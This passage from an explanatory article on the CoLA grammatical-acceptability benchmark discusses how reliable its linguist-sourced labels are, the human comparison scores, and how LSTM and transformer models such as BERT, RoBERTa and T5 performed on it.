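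The comparison favours people, however, because the subset excludes any sentence on which the workers disagreed but keeps sentences that BERT got wrong. The 14-point gap therefore exaggerates the difference between BERT and a typical worker, though it does show that BERT still got many clear cases wrong. The workers also scored below 100, so on some sentences five untrained people independently gave the same answer and the corpus had the opposite one.

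### Where the disagreement comes from

The copying errors the students found came from character recognition in PDFs of the publications. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that such errors affect 1–2% of the corpus. At that rate, only two to four of the 200 sentences would have them.

The appendix to Warstadt and Bowman's paper lists *It was the policeman met that several young students in the park last night* without the asterisk that marks unacceptable sentences. No speaker would accept that string, so the omission is presumably an error.

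Copying errors have a small effect on the score. If 20 of the 300 unacceptable sentences in the example above had lost their asterisks in copying, a perfect judge would reject all 20 and be marked wrong on each, but would still have an MCC of 0.95. The students' majority scored 0.71 or 0.76, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score has other causes.

Warstadt and colleagues attribute the other eleven points of disagreement to missing context and dialect differences, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

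Textbooks explain what their example sentences illustrate, but the students saw only the sentences. For example, the corpus marks *Tom's dog with one eye attacked Frank's with three legs* as unacceptable. A reader may see nothing wrong with it, since *Frank's* can mean *Frank's dog*, but someone who has just read about which words can follow *Frank's* when *dog* is missing will notice the problem immediately.

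The corpus labels Baltin's sentence *The men would have been all working* acceptable, though many speakers would allow only *The men would all have been working*. The label correctly records one person's English, whether Baltin speaks a dialect in which *all* can come later or is simply more tolerant.

Another possible cause is that the linguist misjudged the sentence. Warstadt and colleagues mention the debate about this but take no side in it.

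### The dispute over informal judgments

In "Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research" (2010), the cognitive scientists Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko objected that linguists often rely on their own judgment of a single example, and that knowing which answer would support their theory can influence that judgment. They wanted experiments with many participants, many versions of each sentence and statistical tests. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, summarise the main point of the several critics from that period as the claim that informal methods produce too many false positives, meaning contrasts that ordinary speakers do not perceive. For CoLA, a false positive would usually be a sentence labelled 0 that most people accept.

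Sprouse and Almeida tested the criticism on David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, one of CoLA's larger sources. They took all 469 of its distinct examples that hold for American English and showed them to 440 people with no linguistic training. Some participants gave yes-or-no answers, and others rated each sentence with a number relative to a reference sentence, a method called magnitude estimation. At least 98% of the book's judgments were replicated under each of three statistical analyses.

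Textbook examples might be unusually uncontroversial, so Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, took theirs from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of generative syntax. They randomly sampled 150 examples that its articles marked as bad to some degree, paired each with a better counterpart, and wrote eight versions of every sentence so that no result would depend on one choice of words. One pair was a duplicate, which left 149.

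They recruited 936 Americans online. A third used magnitude estimation, a third rated sentences from 1 to 7, and a third saw both sentences of a pair and picked the better one. The results agreed with the published judgments for 85% to 99% of the pairs, depending on the task and the statistical test. They trust the choice task most because it is the most sensitive to small differences. Agreement on that task was 95%, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.6 points.

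For two contrasts, participants' preferences were the reverse of the published judgments in all three tasks. One article marked *There is likely a man to appear* as unacceptable and *There is likely to appear a man* as acceptable, but participants preferred the first sentence. Sprouse and colleagues do not conclude that the article was wrong. Untrained readers may misread an unusual sentence, and linguists may be better at ignoring irrelevant oddities or may be biased by their theories. Comparing linguists' judgments with experimental results can't show which is right when they differ, or rule out that both are wrong when they agree.

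Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, argue that random sampling makes replication rates hard to interpret, because a sample with many undisputed examples will push the rate towards 100%. One such example, from Adger's textbook, is *\*The bear snuffleds*, which shows that English past-tense verbs take no extra ending. Linzen and Oseki therefore chose 14 published contrasts in Hebrew and 14 in Japanese that they, as native speakers, found doubtful, and added four obvious ones in each language. Volunteers, 76 for Hebrew and 98 for Japanese, rated the sentences from 1 to 7.

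All eight obvious contrasts held up, but seven of the doubtful Hebrew contrasts and four of the doubtful Japanese ones did not. Linzen and Oseki deliberately picked doubtful contrasts, so the result does not mean that a third to a half of published judgments are wrong. They expect the problem to be smaller in English, where far more linguists can notice a bad example and object. They conclude that linguists need experiments only for judgments that other linguists question.

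Half of CoLA comes from textbooks, so the 98% for Adger's book is good evidence that much of the corpus is sound. But the obvious examples are also the easiest for a model to judge. The subtle sentences from research articles are the most likely to be mislabeled, and they include some of the most interesting tests of a model's grammar.

### Why pairs give higher agreement

The students' 13% disagreement with CoLA is more than twice the 5% that Sprouse and colleagues found, even though the students were specialists. A reviewer of the CoLA paper suggested that the difference came from the task, since Sprouse's participants compared sentences and the students judged them one at a time.

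An odd topic or a rare verb makes both sentences in a pair sound worse, and the reader only has to pick the less acceptable one. A reader judging a single sentence has to call it acceptable or unacceptable, and people draw the line between the two in different places.

Two contrasts that held up in Linzen and Oseki's experiments show the difference between choosing within a pair and judging sentences one at a time. A verb-first Hebrew sentence meaning "The books disappeared from the library" has an asterisk in the literature, marking it as unacceptable. Participants rated it 6.06 out of 7, below the 6.81 for the ordinary word order. A Japanese sentence meaning "Who bought what why?" has no asterisk, but participants rated it 2.89, above the 2.24 for its starred partner. People choosing the better sentence in each pair would agree with the linguists both times. If they judged each sentence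 separately as acceptable or not, most would probably accept both Hebrew sentences and reject both Japanese ones, and so disagree with the linguists on one sentence in each pair.

Sprouse and colleagues' own data show a similar effect. When they ignored the pairing and looked for the average rating that best separated 285 clearly marked sentences into good and bad, 27 or 28 sentences were misclassified, depending on the rating task. That is 9.5% or 9.8%, about double the rate for choices within pairs. They think this rate may be an overestimate, because some linguists may use the asterisk more strictly than others, and an experiment can't correct for that afterwards. CoLA has the same problem because it combines asterisks from 23 publications.

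In *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, Juzek and Häussler (2020) drew 50 starred and 50 unmarked sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, without pairing them, and had 111 Americans rate each from 1 to 7. Twenty of the 100 sentences had an average rating on the wrong side of the midpoint. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.457. The average ratings rose almost evenly from the worst sentence to the best, with no clear gap between bad and good.

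Juzek and Häussler doubt that differences in how authors use the asterisk explain much of this. They took sentences only from authors who also used intermediate marks such as "?", so a plain asterisk should have meant that the sentence was clearly unacceptable. If it did not, they argue, linguists could hardly use one another's judgments to build theories. They also object to relying on pairs, because linguists compare sentences across pairs and across papers, and many acceptable examples in the journal are not paired with an unacceptable one.

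Some disagreement with CoLA's labels therefore comes from reducing a graded impression to one of two categories, and would remain even if every linguist had judged carefully.

### Later checks on the labels

The students and the crowdworkers together judged at most 700 sentences, about a fifteenth of the corpus. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of a technique for finding interpretable features inside language models, repeated the students' majority vote with an ensemble of language models. The ensemble's vote differed from 25% of the labels, about twice the students' rate, and the researchers suspect that CoLA is partly mislabelled.

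Their second reason came from several simple classifiers they trained to predict CoLA's labels from a language model's internal activity. On sentences where the ensemble disagreed with the original labels, a classifier that used a single internal feature matched the ensemble more often than an ordinary classifier did, although both had been trained on the original labels.

The 25% figure probably overstates the share of wrong labels. The students are better judges of English than an ensemble of models, and they disagreed with far fewer labels. The internal feature is not independent confirmation, because it also comes from a language model and may share the judges' mistakes. Correcting CoLA with model judgments would also defeat its purpose, since models would then be scored on their agreement with other models.

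Compilers of similar corpora in other languages have mostly relied on human judgments. For *JCoLA*, the Japanese corpus, crowdworkers judged 200 in-domain sentences and all 1,751 out-of-domain ones. Their majority matched the linguists' label on 79.5% of those in-domain sentences. The compilers deleted the 380 out-of-domain sentences, more than a fifth, on which the majority disagreed with the label. Linzen and Oseki's doubts about Japanese judgments make this disagreement less surprising, though judging sentences singly may also have contributed to it.

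*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish corpus that keeps a sentence only if at least three of four annotators gave it the same label. Agreement was very high (0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), but the annotators reported having to read many sentences several times. According to *DaLA*, the Chinese corpus CoLAC takes its labels from native speakers because its compilers consider them more reliable than linguists.

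Filtering like this removes errors, but it also removes sentences that linguists argue about and automatically raises the human score. After the deletions in *JCoLA*, the crowdworkers' majority matches the out-of-domain labels on 100% of the sentences, so the figure no longer measures how well people do.

### What "human level" means on CoLA

Most papers report a human score of 66.4 on CoLA, which comes from the majority vote of five briefly trained crowdworkers on about half of the test set. A model that scores 70 agrees with the judgments in linguistics publications a little more often than those crowdworkers did. The sampling error is about seven points, so the difference might disappear on another 500 sentences.

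A model that outscores the workers on CoLA does not necessarily know English better than they do. The labels are supposed to record what native speakers find acceptable, and the workers' answers are evidence of the same thing. When five workers reject a sentence that a textbook accepts, the textbook may be wrong, or the sentence may need a context they did not have, but the score counts their answer as an error either way.

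A model also has an advantage that has little to do with grammar. It trains on thousands of labels from the same publications as the in-domain test sentences, so it can learn how linguists tend to mark doubtful cases, whereas a worker had 20 examples to learn this from. This could take a model well past the human score, so neither 66.4 nor the students' 71.3 and 76.1 is an upper limit.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found similar problems in SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and in the question-answering test SQuAD. In SuperGLUE, people and models usually faced different numbers of test items, and in one task people answered only 3% of them. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Some official answers were wrong or ambiguous, and a model can sometimes match a wrong answer by learning accidental patterns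 in the training data, which people can't do. Declerck and colleagues also point out that language researchers have often settled for a vague idea of human performance, whereas chess programs had to beat the world champion.

CoLA's human sample is better than some of these, since its 500 random sentences are nearly half of the test set. But the students, who are the closest CoLA has to an expert comparison group, judged development sentences, while the published model scores come from the test set.

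## The first LSTM results, 2018

The best network in the original CoLA paper had an MCC of 0.341 on the in-domain test set and 0.281 on the out-of-domain one, both less than half the score of the linguistics students' majority vote. Warstadt and colleagues built nearly every part of their networks themselves to control how much English text and grammatical information went into each one.

### From raw text to a label

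The researchers first trained an LSTM language model on the 100-million-word British National Corpus. Its vocabulary was the 100,000 most frequent words, with a single placeholder for all others. They trained twenty versions with randomly chosen settings, each for up to a week, and kept the best. Its perplexity was 56.1, which means that predicting each next word was about as hard as choosing among 56 equally likely words.

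An LSTM processes each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Warstadt and colleagues compared three kinds. The first was the set of embeddings that the language model had learned during its training, with one fixed list per word. The second was GloVe, a public set that other researchers had computed from 6 billion words, also with one fixed list per word. The third followed ELMo, a 2018 system in which a word's embedding depends on its context. The researchers made these embeddings by combining the language model's internal states at each word. Because the model processes text from left to right, only the preceding context affects a word's embedding, so *can* has different embeddings in *they can* and *the can*.

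The researchers next pretrained a sentence encoder to tell real sentences from fake ones. The real sentences were the whole British National Corpus, and the fakes were an equal quantity of computer-made text. The language model generated some of the fakes, such as *either excessive tenure does not threaten a value to death*. Others were corpus sentences with some of their words shuffled, such as *what happened in to the empire early the traditional roman portrait?* Neither looks much like a linguist's example, since the shuffled sentence has several faults at once and the generated one is nearly well formed. But a computer can make any number of fakes without a linguist's help, and the researchers expected that learning to detect them would also help the encoder judge acceptability.

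The encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of LSTMs that process the sentence in opposite directions. At each word, it joined their two internal states into one list of numbers. Max-pooling then combined the lists for all the words into one by keeping the largest value at each position. For example, the lists (0.2, −0.5), (0.7, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.4) from a three-word sentence would become (0.7, 0.4). In the best model, each direction contributed 528 numbers, so a sentence of any length became a list of 1,056 numbers. During pretraining, a final layer turned this list into a probability that the sentence was real.

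Warstadt and colleagues then froze the encoder, because they thought CoLA was too small to adjust it safely, and trained a new classifier on the 8,551 CoLA training sentences. The classifier had one hidden layer and an output between 0 and 1. Though much smaller than the encoder, the best classifier had about 1.2 million adjustable weights, or about 140 per training sentence, so it could learn patterns specific to the corpus as well as grammar. For each kind of embedding, the researchers took the five best of twenty encoders and trained ten classifiers on each. The published scores are from the best run.

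### How much English the networks got

Children in affluent American families hear about 45 million words by the age of four, according to a 1992 study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley that Warstadt and colleagues cite. The encoders trained on 100 to 200 million words, two to four times as much. Warstadt and colleagues wanted to stay within a factor of ten of what a learner hears, since a network that needs billions of words would have little bearing on whether children could learn grammar without innate help. They also gave the networks no grammatical annotation, such as Lawrence and colleagues' part-of-speech codes, because children receive none.

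GloVe was trained on many times more text than a child encounters, and Warstadt and colleagues warned that this makes the scores of the networks that used it harder to compare with human scores. The other networks match a child only in the quantity of text. Their corpus consists mostly of writing by adults for adults, half of the text for the real/fake task was fake, and no child gets a list of 8,551 sentences with expert judgments. The researchers argued that the list made little difference because the classifier was meant to extract knowledge that the encoder already had. They also compared the classifier's answers with those of trained linguists, who have experience with such judgments too.

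### Acceptability from probability alone

A language model's probabilities can also be used to judge sentences without a classifier, though Lau and colleagues had found that they first need correcting for sentence length and word frequency. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* argues against accepting every sentence whose probability is above a fixed cut-off. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. Any cut-off above zero would therefore allow only a finite number of acceptable sentences, but English has infinitely many.

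Lau's group proposed several corrections. Warstadt and colleagues used the one called Word LogProb Min-1:

score(*s*) = the minimum, over all words *w* in sentence *s*, of −log *p*(*w*) / log *u*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability that the language model gives the word in its place in the sentence, and *u*(*w*) is the word's share of all words in ordinary text. If a word makes up one in every hundred words of text, *u* is 0.01. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.001, the base-10 logarithms of *p* and *u* are −3 and −2, and the word's score is −1.5. If the model gives another equally common word a probability of 0.1, that word's score is −0.5. A sentence with both words and no lower-scoring word scores −1.5, because a sentence's score is the lowest of its word scores. The base of the logarithm makes no difference, since it cancels in the division.

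Min-1 uses only the worst word in a sentence, which suits linguists' examples because they usually have one fault. In *\*Maryann should leaving*, the probability of *leaving* after *should* ought to be far below its normal rate, and the rest of the sentence can't raise the score. Lau's group had found that Min-1 was among the weakest corrections on their machine-translated sentences, which often have several errors, but one of the best on 133 examples from Adger's textbook. On those examples, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.45 with a model that looks only one word back, but only 0.02 with the group's recurrent network.

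The measure also can't score the acceptable *They drank the pub dry* higher than the unacceptable *\*They drank the pub*, unless the end of the sentence counts as a word. Both sentences begin with the same four words, so a left-to-right model gives those words the same probabilities in each. Adding *dry* can only lower the minimum probability or leave it unchanged.

These scores have no natural boundary between acceptable and unacceptable sentences, so Warstadt and colleagues had to fit one to labelled data. They divided the test sentences into ten parts, found the cut-off that worked best on nine of them, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this until every sentence was classified. No sentence helped to set its own cut-off. But the method did use labels from the out-of-domain publications, which the trained classifiers never had. This gave it an advantage on those sentences, though a small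 one because a single cut-off can't carry much information.

Later research suggests that a cut-off underestimates what a language model has learned. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that a sentence's probability depends both on whether it is grammatical and on how likely anyone is to express its message. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gives *The moons emerge* a lower probability than the ungrammatical *\*The moon emerge*, presumably because people usually write about one moon. In tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they pooled all the sentences, but the differences within pairs did correlate with human judgments. Min-1 reduces this problem by adjusting for word frequency, but it still penalises a common word in an unexpected place,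 such as *pub* after *drank the*.

How strongly a score corrects for word frequency and length also matters. The second favourite of Lau's group, SLOR, is (*p* − *u*)/*ℓ*, where *p* is the logarithm of the sentence's probability under the model, *u* is the logarithm of its probability based on word frequencies alone, and *ℓ* is its length. Warstadt and colleagues also tried SLOR and found it slightly worse overall. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) replaced it with (*p* − β*u* + γ)/*ℓ*, where β and γ are fitted to human ratings. SLOR is the case where β is 1 and γ is 0. The fitted values showed that SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length, and fitting β and γ raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17. The gain was largest for large transformers, so an LSTM from 2018 might have gained little.

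### The test scores

The table gives the best run of each kind of model. "Real/fake" means pretraining on the real/fake task.

| Model | In-domain accuracy | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word embeddings, trained on CoLA | 50.2% | 0.063 | 48.2% | 0.096 |
| Language model with Min-1 and a cut-off | 65.2% | 0.253 | 71.1% | 0.238 |
| Real/fake only, GloVe | 76.6% | 0.302 | 66.0% | 0.063 |
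| Real/fake only, ELMo-style | 75.8% | 0.265 | 70.2% | 0.177 |
| Encoder and classifier trained on CoLA, ELMo-style | 72.6% | 0.278 | 65.1% | 0.155 |
| Real/fake, then CoLA, fixed embeddings | 72.3% | 0.261 | 67.9% | 0.186 |
| Real/fake, then CoLA, GloVe | 70.6% | 0.300 | 60.8% | 0.135 |
| Real/fake, then CoLA, ELMo-style | 77.2% | 0.341 | 73.2% | 0.281 |
| Average student | 85.0% | 0.644 | 87.2% | 0.738 |
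| Majority of five students | 87.0% | 0.695 | 91.0% | 0.815 |

The model in the top row adds up the embeddings of a sentence's words, so word order has no effect on its answer. It was trained on the same CoLA labels as the others but scored barely above zero. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs use word order in a non-trivial way, and the gap between the LSTMs' scores and this model's is wide enough to support that.

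"Neural Network Acceptability Judgments" mainly concluded that networks can gain substantial grammatical knowledge without grammatical annotation. The best evidence comes from the models that never trained on CoLA. The real/fake classifier with ELMo-style embeddings had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.265 in-domain, and the language model with a cut-off scored about 0.25 on both test sets. On roughly 530 sentences, chance can move an MCC by about 0.08 either way, so these scores are clearly above zero.

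"Substantial" is more doubtful. About 69% of the out-of-domain sentences are acceptable, and the best network classified only 73.2% correctly. If the test set has the same share of acceptable sentences, that accuracy and the network's MCC of 0.281 imply that it accepted nearly all the acceptable sentences and rejected about a fifth of the unacceptable ones. If the share is a few points higher, it could have rejected up to two-fifths. In both cases, it accepted most of the unacceptable sentences. The other three networks with classifiers trained on CoLA were less accurate out of domain than a program that accepted every sentence.

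The paper's abstract also states that the researchers' models outperform those of Lau's group. In-domain, the best network does (0.341 against 0.253). Out of domain, its lead (0.281 against 0.238) could easily be due to chance and depends on taking the best run. The out-of-domain average over twenty runs of the same kind of network was 0.223, slightly below the language model's 0.238. A classifier trained on thousands of labels therefore had no clear advantage out of domain over a language model with one fitted number.

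Models that predict each word from only the one, two or three words before it did worse than the LSTM language model. Warstadt and colleagues say this agrees with earlier findings by Lau's group. It does for the translated sentences, but not for Adger's examples, on which such short-range models had done best. The scores Warstadt and colleagues published for their short-range models look unreliable. An earlier version of the paper scored these models with SLOR, and the journal version used Min-1. The in-domain figures changed, as they should with a different scoring method, but the out-of-domain figures are identical in both versions.

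It is much safer to conclude that the networks fall far short of people. The students judged only 100 in-domain and 100 out-of-domain sentences, but the gaps of 0.35 and more than 0.5, respectively, are far too large to be sampling error. The low scores may partly reflect a failure to draw on knowledge the networks already had, because in separate tests on single constructions the language model with a cut-off often beat the networks with trained classifiers, especially on questions and agreement.

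More text did not help much by itself. GloVe's embeddings were trained on about sixty times as many words as the language model's, but the best network used the ELMo-style embeddings, which vary with context. Real/fake pretraining did help, raising the score with ELMo-style embeddings from 0.278 to 0.341 in-domain and from 0.155 to 0.281 out of domain. The paper has no LSTM without pretrained components, since even the encoder trained only on CoLA used embeddings from the language model.

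### How many labels the classifier needs

The journal version of the paper, published in September 2019, includes two experiments on the training data. In the first, Warstadt and colleagues drew random samples of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 sentences from CoLA's 8,551 training sentences. Using the best ELMo-style encoder, they trained twenty classifiers on each sample and twenty on the full set, and tested them on all 1,043 development sentences.

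The MCC rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training sentences, with a small dip between 1,000 and 3,000 that the researchers attributed to the random choice of sentences. They concluded that a corpus ten times the size of CoLA might improve the scores significantly, and that the classifiers could have learned much of what they learned from CoLA with only 300 sentences. So the labels mostly taught the classifier to use grammatical knowledge that the encoder already had.

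The two conclusions are in tension. On a logarithmic curve, going from 100 to 300 sentences produces only about a quarter of the gain between 100 and 8,551, so much of the learning can be over by 300 only if the score was already fairly high at 100. That is plausible, because the ELMo-style real/fake classifier scored 0.265 in-domain with no CoLA labels, and the full training set added less than 0.08. But a score that keeps rising up to 8,551 sentences suggests that the classifier was also learning new facts from the labels, since a classifier that only had to find the right information in the encoder's output should level off once it had found it. CoLA contains many facts of this kind, including which of Levin's verbs allow which patterns, and no sample of 300 sentences could cover them.

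### Different publications held out

The trained classifiers all did worse out of domain. Warstadt and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers had partly specialised in the constructions of the seventeen training publications instead of learning English grammar in general. To check whether the six out-of-domain publications were just unusual, they made five new splits, each time holding out randomly chosen publications until these had more than 750 sentences in total. The table gives the average MCC over twenty runs with the best kind of encoder.

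| Publications held out | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 0.348 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Baltin and Collins's handbook; Bresnan | 0.357 | 0.195 | 0.162 |
| Six research articles | 0.319 | 0.188 | 0.131 |
| Adger's textbook; Dayal; Gazdar | 0.333 | 0.284 | 0.049 |
| Sag, Wasow and Bender's textbook; Baltin; Culicover and Jackendoff | 0.243 | 0.267 | −0.024 |
| Miller's textbook; Baltin and Collins's handbook; Culicover and Jackendoff | 0.349 | 0.285 | 0.064 |

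The networks did better on in-domain sentences in four of the five new splits and slightly worse on them in the other. That reversal could be due to chance, since that split has only about 400 in-domain and 400 out-of-domain test sentences. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the difference between publications is generally real for these networks, and that the choice of publications has a large effect on what they learn. The in-domain advantage averages about 0.08 across the five new splits, so the original split, at 0.125, makes the networks look more specialised than they usually are.

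The difference was smallest in the three new splits that held out a textbook, probably because textbooks cover much the same material, so a network trained on five of them has already seen most of what is in the sixth. The difference was large in the splits that held out only articles, or articles and the handbook. The pattern is not exact, because the original split also holds out a textbook, though more than half of its out-of-domain sentences come from articles.

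Specialisation can't explain the whole difference. The real/fake classifiers that never trained on CoLA had no training publications to specialise in, yet they also did worse out of domain. The one with GloVe fell from 0.302 to 0.063, and the ELMo-style one from 0.265 to 0.177. The original out-of-domain sentences were harder for these networks, though not for the students, who did better on them than on the in-domain ones. Training on CoLA labels raised the ELMo-style network's score by 0.104 out of domain and by 0.076 in-domain. If the classifier had mainly learned patterns specific to the seventeen training publications, the larger gain should have been in-domain. These are single best runs, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that the encoder's limited knowledge was a bigger problem than the classifier's narrow training.

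An earlier version of the paper reports the networks' scores on individual publications. On the in-domain development set, MCC ranged from 0.487 for the ELMo-style network on Ross's dissertation to 0.023 for the GloVe network on Adger's textbook. Each publication probably has only fifty or so sentences in that set, so part of the range is noise.

Warstadt and colleagues thought that closing the gap between scores on sentences from familiar and unfamiliar publications would take new ways to limit overfitting and, more importantly, pretraining that teaches a network more grammar from unlabelled text. BERT's score soon showed that they were right about pretraining.

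## Transformers reach the human score, 2018 to 2022

The best published score on CoLA rose from 35.0 in mid-2018 to 68.6 in July 2019, passing the crowdworkers' score of 66.4. These scores come from GLUE, which introduced CoLA to many researchers with no particular interest in linguistics.

### How GLUE used CoLA

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks into one benchmark to reward models that share knowledge of English across tasks. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Seven tasks use pairs of sentences, and the model judges, for example, whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. CoLA is the only task about grammar.

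To enter, researchers ran their model on the unlabelled test sentences and uploaded its answers to the GLUE website, which returned the scores. The website held CoLA's private labels, which Wang and colleagues had obtained from Warstadt and his co-authors. It calculated a single MCC over all 1,063 test sentences, in-domain and out-of-domain together.

A model's overall GLUE score is the plain average of its nine task scores, so CoLA, with 8,551 training sentences, counts as much as the largest task, with 393,000 sentence pairs. In the early years CoLA had more effect on the overall score in practice, because models had much more room to improve on it. Most of the other tasks use accuracy, and a program that always gives the most common answer does fairly well on them (65.1 on one) but scores 0 on CoLA.

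The simplest of GLUE's own baselines was a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe embeddings, trained separately on each task's labels. It scored 15.7 on CoLA, and 35.0 when ELMo embeddings replaced GloVe. ELMo consists of two language models, one for each reading direction, pretrained on about a billion words. It raised the average over GLUE's nine tasks by 2.5 points, and CoLA's 19.3-point gain accounted for 2.1 of those points. ELMo lowered the scores on three of the other tasks.

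Context-dependent embeddings did not help by themselves. Wang and colleagues also tried CoVe, whose embeddings come from a network trained to translate English into German, and it scored 14.5. Translation mostly requires the meaning of sentences that are already well formed, whereas predicting the next word, as a language model does, depends heavily on grammar. This probably explains much of the gap between CoVe and ELMo, though ELMo was also trained on more text.

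Five ready-made sentence encoders did worst. The researchers froze each encoder and trained only a small classifier on top. Averaging the GloVe embeddings of a sentence's words gave 0.0, which is unsurprising because an average ignores word order. Skip-Thought also scored 0.0, even though it processes words in order. It had learned to generate neighbouring sentences, a task where knowing a sentence's topic helps and its grammar hardly matters. The other three encoders scored between 4.5 and 7.7.

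ELMo's result suggested that a network could learn much of what CoLA tests by predicting words in ordinary text. The natural next step was to pretrain a larger network on word prediction and then fine-tune all of it on CoLA, instead of only using its embeddings.

### Fine-tuning a transformer on CoLA

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained Google's transformer of the same name with a method that became standard. They pretrained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the word pieces in each sequence and training the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage directly followed another in the source text. The larger version, BERT-large, has 24 layers and 340 million weights.

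Suppose the next training sentence is *\*They drank the pub*, with the label 0. The program splits it into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special marker in front. Each piece becomes a list of 1,024 numbers that encodes both the piece and its position. At every layer, the network updates each list with information from all the others. The marker has no meaning of its own, so its list can come to represent the whole sentence.

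After the last layer, a new classifier turns the marker's list into two scores, one for each label. To score a label, it multiplies each number in the list by one of that label's 1,024 weights and adds up the results. These 2,048 weights are the only part of the model that did not exist during pretraining, and they start with random values.

The program then converts the two scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the scores are 1.5 for "acceptable" and 0.5 for "unacceptable", the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Here the correct label is "unacceptable", so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If the network had given that label a probability of 0.95, the loss would have been 0.05.

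Finally, for each of the 340 million weights, the program calculates how the average loss over a batch of 32 sentences would change if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a tiny distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Three passes through CoLA's training set take about 800 of these updates. Devlin and colleagues tried four step sizes for each task and kept the one that worked best on the development set.

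The 2018 LSTM experiments froze the encoder and trained a classifier with about 1.2 million weights. BERT's classifier is much smaller, but fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, which has about 40,000 weights for every training sentence, easily enough to memorise the training set. BERT still generalises, probably because its weights already encode a good deal of English and fine-tuning changes them only slightly.

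### The scores from GPT to DeBERTa

OpenAI's GPT was the first transformer to do well on CoLA, a few months before BERT. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pretrained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it. It scored 45.4 on CoLA, up from the previous best of 35.0. The earlier system with the best GLUE average scored only 18.9 on CoLA. GPT raised that average by 3.9 points, and 2.9 of those points came from CoLA.

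Radford and colleagues' control experiments explain the jump better than the "innate linguistic bias" to which they credited it. The same transformer without pretraining scored 18.9, so most of GPT's performance came from pretraining on books. A one-layer LSTM with the same pretraining scored 30.3, which suggests that the transformer design helped too, although the LSTM was also a much shallower network. GPT's fine-tuning normally included next-word prediction as an extra task. Dropping this task raised its CoLA score to 47.9, and the researchers concluded that the task mainly helps on larger data sets.

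BERT-base, which Devlin and colleagues made the same size as GPT for comparison, scored 52.1, which was 6.7 points higher than GPT. They stress that BERT can use the words on both sides of a given word, while GPT can use only those to its left. That should help with a sentence like *They drank the pub dry*, where the last word changes how to analyse the earlier ones. But BERT-base was also trained on several times more text, so the gain can't all be credited to reading in both directions. BERT-large scored 60.5.

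The next gains came from training on several tasks at once. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) introduced MT-DNN, a version of BERT-large trained on all the GLUE tasks together and then fine-tuned on each. Without the fine-tuning, MT-DNN beat BERT-large on every task except CoLA, which its developers thought was too small and too different from the other tasks to benefit from joint training. After fine-tuning, it scored 62.5 on CoLA.

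Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding*, then raised MT-DNN to 65.4, one point below the crowdworkers. They trained groups of three networks as teachers for four tasks, then trained a single network to match both the teachers' averaged probabilities and the correct labels. The probabilities add information about difficulty, since a probability of only 60% for an answer indicates a hard example. Liu and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to distillation, but CoLA was not one of the four tasks with a teacher, so the effect on its score could only have been indirect.

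Models passed the crowdworkers' score of 66.4 between late May and late July 2019. The leaderboard of 25 July, reproduced in *RoBERTa* (2019), lists four systems above that score, the highest being ALICE at 68.6. All four were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks. The comparison is fairer than it may seem, because the human score is also a combination, the majority vote of five people.

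RoBERTa, from Facebook, has the same design as BERT-large, but its developers pretrained it for longer, in larger batches and on ten times as much text. They also dropped the task of judging whether one passage follows another. Its median score over five runs on the development set was 68.0, compared with 60.6 for BERT-large. So more text and more computing accounted for a large part of the gap to the human score.

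*StructBERT* (2019) tried the more targeted method of adding a pretraining task in which the network restores the order of shuffled words. Its largest gain over BERT on GLUE was 4.8 points, on CoLA. Warstadt and colleagues had used shuffled sentences for a similar purpose in their real/fake task, with a far weaker network.

The clearest evidence on size comes from Google's T5, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 writes its answer as text instead of using a classifier. According to *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022), the input is the sentence preceded by "cola sentence:", and the output is the word "acceptable" or "unacceptable". From smallest to largest, the five versions scored 41.0, 51.1, 61.2, 67.1 and 71.6 on CoLA, and the last two have 3 billion and 11 billion weights. On film reviews,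 the smallest and largest were less than six points apart. Judging sentiment evidently takes a much smaller network than judging acceptability.

| System | Date | CoLA test score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with GloVe | 2018 | 15.7 |
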